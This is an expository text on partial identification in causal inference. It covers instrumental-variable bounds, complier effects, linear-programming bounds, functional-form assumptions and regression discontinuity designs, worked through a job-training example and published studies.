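Many researchers with an instrument report one number instead of an interval. They follow the economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, who sorted people by what they would do with and without the instrument. *Always-takers* take the course whether or not they are invited, *never-takers* never take it, *compliers* take it only if invited, and *defiers* take it only if not invited. Angrist and Imbens assumed there are no defiers. Economists call this assumption monotonicity, but unlike monotone response, it concerns who takes the treatment rather than what the treatment does.

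If there are no defiers, we can compute the size of each group from the records. The 20% of the uninvited who trained are always-takers, the 20% of the invited who did not train are never-takers, and the remaining 60% of the population are compliers. The invitation can only have changed the outcomes of compliers. It raised the job rate from 0.46 to 0.64, a difference of 0.18 averaged over the whole population, so the average effect on compliers is 0.18/0.60 = 0.30.

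Nobody can observe whether there are defiers, because we see each person only with an invitation or only without one. The records can still contradict the assumption that there are none, for instance if a larger share of the uninvited than of the invited trained and stayed jobless. The assumption is least believable when the instrument is a person. Cui and colleagues give the example of defendants assigned at random to one of two judges. One judge need not be stricter than the other in every case, so some defendants may be convicted only by the more lenient one. Defiers would also invalidate the calculation for the training course. If 10% of the population were defiers and 70% compliers, an average gain of 0.20 for compliers and an average loss of 0.40 for defiers would produce the same 0.30.

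The effect on the whole population also depends on two job rates that no one has seen. Write θ_A for the job rate the always-takers would have had without the course, and θ_N for the rate the never-takers would have had with it. The records give the other means. They show that 70% of always-takers had jobs with the course and that 40% of never-takers had jobs without it, so

$$
\text{ATE} = 0.6(0.30) + 0.2(0.70 - \theta_A) + 0.2(\theta_N - 0.40) = 0.24 + 0.2(\theta_N - \theta_A).
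$$

The ATE equals the complier effect only if θ_N exceeds θ_A by 0.30. The never-takers may have stayed away because they already had good prospects or expected the course to be useless to them, in which case the complier effect overstates the ATE. Setting θ_A to 1 and θ_N to 0 gives an ATE of 0.04, and the reverse gives 0.44. These are the same bounds as intersecting the two halves gives, so ruling out defiers yields the complier effect but does not narrow the range for the ATE.

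### The dispute over the complier effect

Manski's criticism of researchers who switch to an effect they can estimate also applies to those who report only the complier effect. An official considering whether to make the course compulsory needs to know the average effect on everyone. The compliers are only the people who would take the course if they received this particular invitation, but not without it. A more generous invitation, with travel expenses paid, would have had a different group of compliers. Compliers also can't be identified individually, because a quarter of the invited participants are always-takers and nothing in the records distinguishes them from the rest.

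Imbens answered similar criticism from the economists Angus Deaton, James Heckman and Sergio Urzúa in a 2010 article, *Better LATE Than Nothing*. (LATE stands for local average treatment effect, the economists' name for the complier effect.) He accepted that compliers are rarely the group researchers would choose to study. But he preferred a credible answer about some people to an answer about everyone that depends on indefensible assumptions, and he thought researchers could report the complier effect alongside bounds for the whole population.

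The training example supports reporting both the bounds and the complier effect. If all the uninvited participants had found jobs, and not just 70% of them, the bounds on the ATE would still be 0.04 to 0.44, but the difference between the halves would fall to 0.12 and the complier effect to 0.20. The complier effect therefore adds information to the bounds, and it is what the organisers need if they are deciding whether to send the same letter to the other half. A decision about compulsory training also requires the bounds, which few researchers report. According to Locher, Richardson and Stensrud (2026), in *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables*, a survey of more than 300 instrument studies in leading journals of medicine, epidemiology, economics and political science found none that used partial identification.

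Locher and colleagues suggest keeping the ATE as the target and asking how extreme the unseen means would have to be to change a decision. They reanalysed a trial of extra MRI screening for 40,373 women with very dense breast tissue. Of the invited women, 41% did not have the scan, and no one in the control group could have it, so there were no always-takers. Among compliers, screening lowered the incidence of breast cancer by 0.0042. The bounds on the ATE run from −0.0045 to 0.402, and the upper bound is so high because it assumes that every never-taker would develop cancer after an MRI scan. Screening would do harm on average only if it raised the never-takers' incidence from 0.0049 to more than 0.011. If we assume that screening could multiply their risk by at most 1.2, the ATE lies between −0.0045 and −0.0021, which means that screening lowers incidence on average.

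Locher and colleagues also revisited an American experiment that offered some people access to Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. Of those offered it, 57% did not enrol, and 13% of the control group obtained coverage anyway. The complier effect on health care use was 0.193, and the bounds on the ATE were −0.288 to 0.416. Even if every always-taker would have used care without insurance, the ATE is positive unless insurance would lower use among never-takers by more than 0.056. A drop that large is hard to believe, because insurance makes care cheaper.

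They then tried a bolder assumption, that never-takers and compliers differ with insurance by no more than they visibly differ without it, and likewise for always-takers and compliers. The range shrank to between 0.139 and 0.220. This assumption deserves more suspicion. In the training example, compliers and never-takers have the same job rate without the course, so it would force their rates with the course to be equal too, and the ATE would be exactly 0.30. But if the never-takers stayed away because they knew that the course would not help them, their job rate with it would be lower than the compliers', however alike the two groups look without it. (Some researchers instead extrapolate from compliers to everybody else by fitting a curve, which requires a functional-form assumption.)

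### Bounds as a linear program

Intersecting the ranges uses only the fact that the means of Y(1) and Y(0) are the same in both halves, but a random invitation makes the entire mix of people the same. Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, noted that earlier bounds by James Robins and by Manski were not sharp for this reason, and showed how to calculate sharp ones. Their 1997 article in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* gave the bounds in the form that researchers now use.

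The method begins by listing every possible type of person. With a yes-or-no invitation, treatment and outcome, there are four ways to respond to the invitation (the compliance types, with defiers allowed) and four ways for the job outcome to respond to the course. A person may have a job either way, only with the course, only without it, or in neither case. Combining the two sets gives sixteen *response types*. The unknowns are the shares of the population in each type, written q, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

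The data supply equations. For example, the invited people who trained and have jobs are the compliers and always-takers who would have jobs with the course, so

$$
q_{C,\text{either}} + q_{C,\text{with}} + q_{A,\text{either}} + q_{A,\text{with}} = 0.56 .
$$

Each of the eight shares recorded for the two halves gives one such equation. The equations are all linear because none multiplies one unknown by another. The ATE is linear too, because it equals the total share of people who have a job only with the course minus the total share who have one only without it. The lower and upper bounds are the smallest and largest values of the ATE that the equations allow. Finding the smallest or largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints is a *linear program*, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

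For the training example, the two solutions below give the lower and upper bounds on the ATE. In each cell, the figure before the slash is for the population with the smallest ATE, and the figure after it is for the population with the largest. Neither population has any defiers.

| Has a job | Never-takers | Compliers | Always-takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either way | 0 / 0.08 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.14 / 0 |
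| Only with the course | 0 / 0.12 | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0 / 0.14 |
| Only without the course | 0.08 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.06 / 0 |
| Not at all | 0.12 / 0 | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0 / 0.06 |

In the first population the ATE is 0.18 − 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.04, and in the second it is 0.12 + 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.44. Both populations reproduce every recorded figure, so the bounds are sharp.

Here the linear program gives the same answer as intersecting the ranges, and Locher and colleagues show that the two methods always agree when there are no defiers. They can differ when the data imply that some people are defiers. Suppose that 60% of the invited trained and all of them got jobs, while the other 40% stayed away and none did. Among the uninvited, 20% trained and got no job, 10% had a job without training, and 70% had neither. Intersecting the ranges gives an ATE between 0.3 and 0.7. But the 20% who trained uninvited are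 jobless after the course, and everyone who trained when invited got a job, so people like them must stay away when invited, which makes them defiers. Everyone who stayed away when invited is jobless, so this 20% would be jobless without the course as well. The mean of Y(0) is then exactly 0.10, and the ATE is between 0.5 and 0.7. The linear program gives this narrower range because it requires each type of person to make up the same share of both halves.

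Balke and Pearl also solved the program with symbols in place of the data, so analysts can compute the bounds from formulas without solving a linear program. The lower bound is the largest of eight expressions in the recorded shares, and the upper bound is the smallest of eight others. In the training example, the largest expression for the lower bound is the share of the invited who trained and have jobs, plus the share of the uninvited who neither trained nor have jobs, minus one, or 0.56 + 0.48 − 1 = 0.04. MRCIEU's R package *bpbounds* applies the formulas for instruments with two or three categories. It also covers cases in which one study recorded the instrument and the outcome and another recorded the instrument and the treatment.

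One of Balke and Pearl's examples uses 337 men from a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol. They counted a man as treated if he took enough of his prescribed dose, and as a success if his cholesterol fell by at least 28 points. Among men assigned to the drug, 47.3% were treated and succeeded, 13.9% were treated and did not succeed, and 38.8% took too little to count as treated. In the placebo group nobody took the drug, and 8.1% succeeded. The mean of Y(0) is therefore 0.081, and the mean of Y(1) is between 0.473 and 0.861, so the ATE is between 0.392 and 0.780. Even with this much noncompliance, the bounds show that the drug would raise the success rate by at least 39 percentage points if everyone took it.

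That conclusion depends on the exclusion restriction, which is doubtful here because a man who took half his dose counts as untreated. Of the men assigned to the drug, 7.3% took too little and still succeeded, which is a success rate of 19% among the never-takers. In the placebo group, 8.1% of the men succeeded. If the exclusion restriction holds, never-takers account for 7.3 points of that and compliers for only 0.8, so the compliers' success rate without the drug is about 1%. Perhaps never-takers have a far better chance than compliers of improving without treatment, or perhaps their partial doses worked. The groups are small, so chance could also explain some of the gap.

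### More assumptions and more variables

Once the bounds are written as a linear program, an analyst can add assumptions as further constraints. Lafférs (2015), in *Bounding Average Treatment Effects using Linear Programming*, does this for the effect of a mother's college education on her child's. The unknowns are the population shares of each combination of potential outcomes, schooling and a monotone instrument, such as a grandparent's education. Monotone response sets to zero the shares of children who would finish college only if their mother had not. Monotone selection requires one weighted sum of shares to be at least as large as another, and this constraint is linear because the data give the share of mothers with a degree. The bounds are sharp because the program searches every population that fits the data and the assumptions. The analyst doesn't have to derive a formula for them.

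The program also yields a *Lagrange multiplier* for each constraint, which measures how far the bound would move if the analyst loosened that constraint slightly. Lafférs uses the multipliers to explain why an assumption that seems irrelevant can start to matter once another is relaxed. In the training example, with monotone response, the lower bound is 0.18 whether or not there are defiers. If the course instead keeps 2% of the population out of a job they would otherwise have had, the lower bound falls to 0.16 without defiers. With defiers it falls to 0.14, because a defier whom the course harms both lowers the ATE and raises the difference between the invited and the uninvited. In Lafférs's data, mild departures from the assumptions widened the bounds substantially, as did allowing for a small fraction of missing records.

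Background characteristics can narrow the bounds without any new assumption about potential outcomes. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (Levis et al., 2023) applies Balke and Pearl's formulas within groups of people with similar characteristics, then averages the results. This can raise the lower bound, which is the largest of several expressions, because the largest expression can differ between groups. Averaging each group's largest value never gives a lower result than averaging each expression across groups and then taking the largest, and it gives a higher one when no single expression is largest in every group.

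Problems with more variables than an instrument, a treatment and an outcome are usually described with a causal diagram, in which arrows show which variables may affect which others. If the diagram implies that two hidden causes are independent, the probability that both take certain values is the product of two unknowns, and the program is no longer linear. Duarte and colleagues (2024) handle this general case for variables with a limited number of values. Their software, autobound, turns the diagram, the data and the question into a *polynomial program*, whose equations may contain such products, and searches for the smallest and largest answers. The search can take a very long time. If the analyst stops it early, the reported range is still valid, because it contains every answer that the data and the diagram allow, but it may not be sharp. The software also reports how much too wide the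 range might be. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) builds on this work. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) proves exactly when a single linear program is enough to give sharp bounds, using conditions that an analyst can check on the diagram.

Symbolic solvers produce formulas instead of numbers. *A General Method for Deriving Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (Sachs and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which a computer lists the corners of the region defined by the constraints of a companion linear program, the *dual*. Each corner gives one expression, and the lower bound is the largest of them. Under the method's conditions on the diagram and the question, the bounds are valid and sharp. If the analyst also knows that certain hidden common causes are absent, the bounds remain valid but may be too wide, because the program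 does not use that knowledge. The R package causaloptim lets users draw the diagram on screen and returns the formulas. According to *Accessible Computation of Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (2022), Balke's original program for this purpose struggled with all but very simple problems, and listing the corners was the slow step.

*Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds* (2026) proves that, for instruments, the number of expressions in any set of sharp formulas grows exponentially with the number of values the outcome can take, so better software cannot avoid this growth. It also gives explicit sharp formulas for an instrument with two values, which makes moderately detailed outcomes manageable. The bounds for one dataset can still be calculated without formulas. With a yes-or-no invitation, a yes-or-no course and an outcome with ten levels, there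 are only 400 response types, and a linear program of that size is easy to solve.

The number of tools makes it hard to choose one. In *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, Maringgele (2025) attributes the slow uptake of partial identification partly to scattered software and a shortage of head-to-head comparisons, and offers a Python package that runs several methods, including autobound and causaloptim, through one interface.

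### Neural networks that output bounds

In 2026 several groups trained neural networks to produce bounds directly. They simulate many populations, draw a dataset from each, and train a network to predict the causal quantity from the dataset. The trained network can take a new dataset and return an answer in seconds or less, without further training. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) is an introduction to such networks. Most of them assume that the researcher has measured everything that affects both treatment and outcome, so the effect is point identified. With an instrument the effect usually isn't point identified, so the training has to allow for a range of answers.

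Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2026), in *IV-ICL*, simulate populations by drawing the shares of Balke and Pearl's sixteen response types at random. Their network outputs a probability distribution for the average effect, and they take its central 99 per cent range as the bounds. In simulations with known sharp bounds, this range contained them in all ten runs. They also built tests from randomised experiments, including one on class size in American schools. They invented an instrument and a treatment that depended on hidden characteristics, then kept only the pupils whose invented treatment matched the real one. This creates hidden differences between the groups but leaves the true average effect known. With a weak instrument, the network's interval for reading scores was 0.23 times as wide as the no-assumption bounds, compared with 0.66 for an estimate that used Balke and Pearl's formulas,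 and it contained the experimental result every time.

An interval can contain the true effect and still miss part of the identified set. Balke and Pearl's formulas give the sharp bounds, so an interval about a third as wide probably leaves out effects that the data allow. Error in the formula-based estimate may explain part of the difference in width, but part of it probably comes from the researchers' choice of populations to simulate. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not formally guarantee valid intervals when real data differ from the simulations.

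Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, reject this way of obtaining bounds. However large the dataset, it can reveal only the two ends of the identified set, so the spread of probability between them depends entirely on the simulated populations. Their network therefore predicts the upper and lower bounds directly, with a margin for each. It handles hidden confounding of limited strength, not instruments. In tests on populations like those in its training, the 90% margins contained the true upper bound 90.3% of the time and the true lower bound 89.5% of the time. Nothing guarantees the same accuracy on other populations.

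Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, come closest to a guarantee. Their simulations can produce every possible causal system with a limited number of values for each variable, so no effect that fits the data is ruled out in advance. They use the full range of the network's distribution, untrimmed, as the bounds. They prove that this range converges to the identified set as the dataset grows, provided that the network has learned to reproduce the exact probabilities. The proof gives no guarantee for a dataset of ordinary size. In tests with 400 observations, the network's intervals and those of an established sampling method had the same average width, 0.63, but the network took 25 milliseconds to compute them and the sampling method took 1.5 seconds. The tests used only two yes-or-no variables, a case in which simple formulas already give the exact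 bounds.

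## Decide how much functional form to assume

Once the analyst uses the invitation and rules out defiers, the only unknowns in the training example are θ_N, the never-takers' job rate with the course, and θ_A, the always-takers' job rate without it. Many researchers estimate such unknowns by fitting a curve to the groups they can observe and extrapolating to the others. Restricting the curve's shape is a *functional-form assumption*, and it can shrink the range for the ATE to a single number. The analyst can see how much of the narrowing comes from this assumption by loosening it while keeping the data the same.

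### Job rates along a scale of reluctance

Let u be a person's position when everyone is ranked by reluctance to train, from 0 for the keenest to 1 for the most reluctant. People up to 0.2 take the course without an invitation, and people up to 0.8 take it with one. Always-takers are therefore between 0 and 0.2, compliers between 0.2 and 0.8, and never-takers above 0.8. The ranking works only if there are no defiers, because a defier, who takes the course only when not invited, would have to be both below 0.2 and above 0.8.

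Let m₁(u) be the share of people at position u who would have jobs with the course, and m₀(u) the share who would have jobs without it. Economists call these *marginal treatment response* curves. The gap between them at u is the average effect on people with that degree of reluctance, and the ATE is the average gap over the whole line:

$$
\text{ATE} = \int_0^1 \left[m_1(u) - m_0(u)\right] du .
$$

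The records show each curve's average height over each of two stretches, but never its height at a single position.

| | Always-takers (0 to 0.2) | Compliers (0.2 to 0.8) | Never-takers (0.8 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the course, m₁ | 0.70 | 0.70 | θ_N |
| Without the course, m₀ | θ_A | 0.40 | 0.40 |

As before, the ATE is 0.24 + 0.2(θ_N − θ_A), which depends on how m₁ continues above 0.8 and how m₀ continues below 0.2.

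### Straight lines, quadratics and any shape

Suppose both curves are straight lines. The average of a straight line over a stretch is its height in the middle of the stretch, and the three middles, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, are equally spaced. The line for m₁ therefore changes by the same amount from compliers to never-takers as from always-takers to compliers, and similarly for m₀ in the other direction:

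$$
\theta_N = 2(0.70) - 0.70 = 0.70, \qquad \theta_A = 2(0.40) - 0.40 = 0.40 .
$$

The ATE is then 0.24 + 0.2(0.30) = 0.30 exactly. If 80% of the always-takers had been employed, the same arithmetic would have given θ_N = 0.60, again as a single value. A straight line can match any two averages, so the data could rule out this assumption only if the extended line went below 0 or above 1.

Now allow each curve to bend once, as a quadratic. A quadratic has three coefficients and the records fix two averages, so one coefficient is free. Every quadratic that matches the records for m₁ has the form

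$$
m_1(u) = 0.70 + c\left(u^2 - \tfrac{2}{3}u + \tfrac{4}{75}\right).
$$

The expression in brackets averages zero over the always-takers and zero over the compliers, so changing c does not change either known average. The expression is furthest from zero at u = 1, where it equals 0.387. The job rate there, 0.70 + 0.387c, must be between 0 and 1, so c is between −1.81 and 0.776. Over the never-takers the expression averages 4/15, or 0.267. Multiplying this by the two limits for c and adding 0.70 gives a θ_N between 0.217 and 0.907.

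The calculation for m₀ is the same, except that 1 − u replaces u and 0.40 replaces 0.70. The free coefficient is between −1.03 and 1.55, so θ_A is between 0.124 and 0.814. The smallest ATE is 0.24 + 0.2(0.217 − 0.814) = 0.121, and the largest is 0.24 + 0.2(0.907 − 0.124) = 0.397.

If the curves can have any shape, both unknown rates can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the bounds are those from the instrument alone.

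| Shape of the curves | θ_A | θ_N | ATE | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Quadratics between 0 and 1 | 0.124 to 0.814 | 0.217 to 0.907 | 0.121 to 0.397 | 0.276 |
| Any shape | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.04 to 0.44 | 0.40 |

These records cannot distinguish the three rows, and neither could a larger sample, because every curve that a row allows reproduces the same participation and job rates. Each curve also gives the compliers an effect of 0.30. An analyst who reports 0.30 and one who reports 0.04 to 0.44 have the same evidence and disagree only about how much the curve relating job prospects to an unobserved scale can bend.

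Allowing one bend restores more than two thirds of the width that the range lost under the straight-line assumption. Raising the polynomial's order allows more bends and widens the range further, toward a limit of 0.04 to 0.44.

### A simulated population with a known answer

Mogstad, Santos and Torgovitsky (2018) turned this exercise into a general method in *Using Instrumental Variables for Inference About Policy Relevant Treatment Parameters*. The analyst chooses which shapes to allow and which effect to estimate, provided that effect is a weighted average of the two curves. A linear program then finds the smallest and largest values of the effect among the curves that fit the data. Those curves must also reproduce the complier effect, so a doubtful assumption about other people cannot change the part of the answer that comes from the instrument.

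They illustrated the method with a simulated population, a yes-or-no outcome and an instrument whose three values bring participation to 35%, 60% and 70%. The target is the average effect on everyone between positions 0.35 and 0.90, the people who would join if a stronger policy raised participation from 35% to 90%. No value of the instrument brings in those above 0.70. In the simulated population, the target effect is 0.046.

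| What the analyst uses | Bounds | Width |
|---|---|---|
| One instrumental-variable estimate | −0.421 to 0.500 | 0.921 |
| The same, plus the ordinary regression estimate | −0.411 to 0.500 | 0.911 |
| The instrumental-variable estimate split into two | −0.320 to 0.407 | 0.727 |
| All the information in the mean outcomes | −0.138 to 0.407 | 0.545 |
| The same, with decreasing curves | −0.095 to 0.077 | 0.172 |
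| The same, with decreasing polynomials of order nine | 0.000 to 0.067 | 0.067 |

The first four rows assume nothing about shape. The width falls by two fifths across them because the analyst uses more of the same records, so an interval built from a single published estimate can be much wider than it needs to be. The last two rows add assumptions about shape but no further data. One is that the curves decrease, which means that keener people would do at least as well as more reluctant ones, with or without the treatment. This removes about two thirds of the remaining width, and assuming smoothness removes most of the rest.

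Decreasing quadratic curves generated the data, so both restrictions were true in this population, but nobody would know that in a real study. The lower bound of zero, which would let a policymaker rule out harm, depends on the smoothness assumption. Assuming only that the curves are decreasing allows an effect of −0.095.

Mogstad and colleagues also moved the upper end of the target group while keeping the decreasing polynomials. At 0.60 and 0.70, which are participation rates in the data, the bounds shrink to a point. Between those rates they are very tight, and above 0.70 they widen steadily. An error in the assumed shape therefore matters little for people just beyond those the instrument affects, but a great deal when the analyst extrapolates much further.

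In the training example, the same two restrictions reduce the bounds on the ATE to a single value. Always-takers and compliers have the same average job rate with the course, so a decreasing m₁ has to be flat from 0 to 0.8. Likewise, m₀ has to be flat from 0.2 to 1. If the curves can take any permitted decreasing shape outside those stretches, θ_N is at most 0.70, θ_A is at least 0.40, and the ATE is between 0.04 and 0.30. But a polynomial that is flat over a stretch is flat everywhere, so decreasing polynomials of any order give exactly 0.30, the same as straight lines. An analyst could describe this assumption as "decreasing and smooth", which sounds mild even though it removes the whole interval. The exact result depends on the equal job rates. If the rates were 0.71 for always-takers and 0.70 for compliers, decreasing polynomials would give a range that widened as their order rose.

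Brinch, Mogstad and Wiswall, in *Beyond LATE with a discrete instrument*, had earlier used polynomials to obtain single answers. Their curves can have only as many coefficients as the instrument's values can determine, so a yes-or-no instrument requires straight lines. They applied the method to the effect of family size on how well children do, and found effects that differed in size and even sign between families, which a complier effect alone would have hidden. The weakness is that the number of instrument values determines the permitted shape but not the true one. For example, the number of kinds of letter the organisers send doesn't affect how job prospects vary with reluctance.

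A restriction may also fail to narrow the range for the quantity an analyst cares about. Kim (2014), in *Partial Identification of Distributional Parameters in Triangular Systems*, compared three restrictions in a model where people choose whether to be treated. The first assumes that people keener to be treated tend to have better outcomes, as might happen if people motivated to train also work harder. It narrowed the ranges for the distributions of outcomes with and without the treatment, but not for the share of people who gain. The second assumes that, among people equally reluctant to be treated, those who do well with the treatment also tend to do well without it. It narrowed only the range for the joint distribution of the two outcomes. The third, monotone response, narrowed all four ranges.

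### Hours of training and years of schooling

Functional form matters even more when the treatment is an amount. With a yes-or-no treatment, the worst-case bounds on the mean of Y(1) are as wide as the share of people who were not treated. If people instead choose how many hours to attend, hardly anyone attends for exactly 37.5 hours, so almost every outcome at that dose is missing, and each person's response could jump there. *A Class of Algorithms for General Instrumental Variable Models* (Kilbertus, Kusner and Silva, 2020) cites proofs that without any restriction on the shape of the response, the bounds for such a treatment are useless even with a valid instrument. In principle, limiting the number of jumps is enough to give useful bounds.

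Researchers usually assume that the outcome is a curve in the dose plus an individual error term, which lets them recover the whole curve from an instrument. But this assumption means that an extra hour has exactly the same effect on everyone, and Mogstad and Torgovitsky (2024) argue in *Instrumental Variables with Unobserved Heterogeneity in Treatment Effects* that differences between people are often an essential part of economic applications. Kilbertus and colleagues add that no diagnostic test is available, because the model allows the error to be related to the dose in any way.

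One alternative gives each person their own response curve, drawn from a family the analyst chooses, such as straight lines, quadratics or curves fitted by a neural network. Among the mixtures of curves that reproduce the data, a program searches for those that give the highest and lowest average outcome at a given dose. In one simulated population, the average response was 0.3 times the square of the dose, and a hidden factor changed each person's response.

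With a weak instrument and strong hidden confounding, the data were least informative and the assumed shape mattered most. Straight-line responses gave bounds that excluded the true effect, and the error went unnoticed. More flexible families gave bounds that included the true effect but were very wide. With a strong instrument and weak confounding, no mixture of straight lines could reproduce the data, so the program returned no bounds, which made the error visible. Quadratic responses then gave bounds that almost coincided with the true curve.

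Kilbertus and colleagues also applied the method to a British survey of family spending from 1995 and 1996 to study how total spending affects the share spent on food, using the gross earnings of the head of the household as the instrument. The bounds were narrow enough to be informative about the sign and size of the effect, and they widened as the permitted curves became more flexible. Kilbertus and colleagues warn that the search can stop before it reaches the true maximum or minimum, which makes the reported range too narrow. Their program also assumes that the coefficients of people's curves follow normal distributions, which is itself a functional-form assumption.

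Economic theory sometimes suggests the shape of a relationship without giving its formula. Many models of education assume diminishing returns to each further year of schooling. Okumura and Usui added this assumption, *concavity*, to monotone response and monotone selection. The average wages by schooling given earlier show how concavity works. Men who stopped after 12 years had an average log wage of 2.727, and monotone selection alone allowed that average to be as high as 3.251 if they had completed 16 years.

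For simplicity, we treat the men with less than 12 years of schooling, who averaged 2.516, as having exactly 10. Under monotone selection, the high-school graduates would have averaged at least 2.516 if they had stopped at 10 years, so their last two years added at most 0.211, or 0.106 a year. Under concavity, four more years would add at most 0.422, so the high-school graduates would average at most 3.149 with 16 years. Concavity also raises the lower bound on college graduates' average with 12 years from 2.727 to 2.761, the value at 12 years on the straight line from 2.516 at 10 years to 3.251 at 16.

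With the full data by single years of schooling, Okumura and Usui obtained an upper bound of 0.083 for the average return to each of the four years of college, or 0.096 after a correction for bias. Their bounds for individual years are between 7% and 57% of the bounds from the two direction assumptions alone. Many of the estimates in Card's survey, which go up to 0.132, are above the new upper bound, and Okumura and Usui conclude that the higher ones are probably too high. Most of those estimates are based on a straight line, which is concave, so they rely on a stronger shape assumption than the bounds do. They exceed the bounds because they don't allow for abler people staying in school longer, or because they use an instrument that may not be valid.

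This conclusion fails if a year of schooling can be worth more than the one before. Employers might pay little extra for three years of college but much more for a degree, and the jump in wages at the fourth year would violate concavity. An analyst who suspects this could impose concavity within high school and within college but not at graduation, and accept wider bounds.

### Limits on curvature at a cut-off

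A milder functional-form assumption limits how sharply a curve can bend without specifying its formula. Economists use such limits in *regression discontinuity* designs, in which a rule assigns treatment to everyone on one side of a cut-off, such as a scholarship for every student who scores above a fixed level on a test. If students just below the cut-off resemble those just above it, the jump in outcomes at the cut-off is the average effect on students there. To measure the jump, the researcher has to estimate the height of the untreated students' curve at the cut-off using only students who scored below it.

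Consider a separate invented scheme, in which everyone aged 25 or over takes a course and nobody younger can. The job rate is 0.36 at age 23, 0.38 at age 24 and 0.60 at age 25. A straight line through the first two rates puts the untreated rate at 25 at 0.40 and the effect at 0.20. Suppose instead that the yearly change in the job rate can itself change by at most M per year, which is a cap on the second derivative of the curve. The untreated rate at 25 is then between 0.40 − M and 0.40 + M. If M is 0.01, the effect is between 0.19 and 0.21, and if M is 0.05, it is between 0.15 and 0.25. The width is 2M, so the cap alone sets it. (Job rates at younger ages might narrow the range somewhat.)

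*Optimized Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2017) makes the same point more generally. If there are no observations right at the cut-off, the effect is not point identified, but limiting how much the outcome curve can bend gives an interval for the effect. With a variable such as exact income, a large sample will include some people very close to the cut-off, so the bending matters less. With ages in whole years, test scores or numbers of employees, a gap remains however large the sample is.

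Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can estimate the cap from the data and still guarantee correct intervals for every curve the analyst wanted to allow. Armstrong and Kolesár (2016) explain why in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*. A sample can easily miss a sharp bend close to the cut-off, so a curve with such a bend looks the same as a smooth one. Procedures without an explicit cap choose one implicitly, often by using only observations so near the cut-off that bending should be negligible. Armstrong and Kolesár show how to calculate the cap that such a choice implies, and recommend that researchers report it. They also offer a rule of thumb for setting the cap from the data, but it is reliable only under additional assumptions about the curve. *Optimized Inference in Regression Kink Designs* (2021) reports the same difficulty in designs where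 a rule changes the slope of a treatment at a threshold, such as a benefit that stops rising with past earnings.

Armstrong and Kolesár reanalysed a study of Head Start, the American programme for poor preschool children. In 1965 the federal government helped the 300 poorest counties write their funding applications. Jens Ludwig and Douglas Miller compared counties on either side of the cut-off and found that the help reduced child deaths from causes the programme targeted by 1.1 to 1.9 per 100,000, depending on how wide a range of counties they used. The average in counties without help was 2.15. They fitted straight lines on each side of the cut-off, and their margins of error did not allow for curvature. When Armstrong and Kolesár allowed for curvature up to a set limit, the margins of error were much wider, unless the limit was so low that the curves were almost straight.

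Kolesár and Rothe (2016), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, tested the straight-line assumption with a made-up treatment whose true effect is zero. They took the wages of 170,693 employed American men and treated every man aged 40 or over as if he had received it. They then drew thousands of random samples, fitted a straight line on each side of 40 and recorded how often the usual 95% interval contained zero.

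| Ages included | Jump in log wage with all the data | Intervals containing zero, samples of 500 | Samples of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 45 | −0.008 | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| 30 to 50 | −0.023 | 94.4% | 82.9% |
| 25 to 55 | −0.063 | 89.9% | 15.3% |
| 16 to 64 | −0.140 | 66.7% | 0.0% |

Men's wages rise quickly when they are young and level off later, so fitting a straight line on each side of age 40 over the whole age range produces a false 13% drop in wages at 40. Larger samples make this worse because the intervals narrow around the wrong number. With 10,000 men, none of the intervals contained the true value of zero. A quadratic on each side reduced the false jump to −0.001, and 96% of its intervals contained zero. The researchers could see the right answer here because the data included workers of every age and nobody had been treated, whereas in a real study the treated and untreated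 curves never overlap.

The cap has to come from outside the data, so it should be a number that people can judge, and few people have an opinion about a second derivative. *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs under Monotonicity* (2020) instead proposes a cap on the slope, which limits how much the outcome can change when the variable that determines treatment changes by one unit. In the scheme for people aged 25 or over, someone who knows the local labour market might accept that the untreated job rate changes by at most 0.03 per year of age. The untreated rate at 25 would then be between 0.35 and 0.41. If the rate also doesn't fall with age among people in their twenties, it is between 0.38 and 0.41, and the effect is between 0.19 and 0.22. Kolesár and Rothe suggest instead assuming that a fitted line misses the curve at the cut-off by no more than it does elsewhere. In their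 examples this gave quite wide intervals unless they restricted the range of data.

### The case for parametric models

A *parametric* model describes a relation completely with a few numbers, as a straight line does. Researchers have good reasons to use such models. The organisers can't tell from an interval of 0.04 to 0.44 whether training 100 people would put 4 or 44 of them into work, and they may have to decide this month. Parametric models also need fewer observations for a given precision. Any decision about people whom no experiment has reached requires extrapolation, which a model makes explicit.

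Allowing every shape also has a drawback, because it lets in implausible ones. The lower bound of 0.04 requires the job rate with the course to average 0.70 up to position 0.8 and to be zero beyond it. Position 0.8 is where this particular letter stops working, and it would be an odd coincidence if the course became useless at the same point. Mogstad and colleagues similarly defend smooth curves as a way to exclude jumps that are unlikely to describe how people's choices relate to their prospects. This is a good reason to rule out a sudden drop, but not a steep decline, which could occur if the never-takers stay away because the course can't help them.

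Theory can also supply structure. Shaikh and Vytlacil (2005), in *Threshold Crossing Models and Bounds on Treatment Effects*, discuss a standard model of training and employment. A person takes the course if the expected benefit exceeds the cost, and has a job if the wage on offer exceeds the lowest wage they would accept. Economic reasoning supports both threshold rules. To estimate the effect of training, researchers usually also assume that the measured influences on each decision combine linearly and that the hidden influences follow a joint normal distribution. The resulting model, the *bivariate probit*, gives a single number for the effect.

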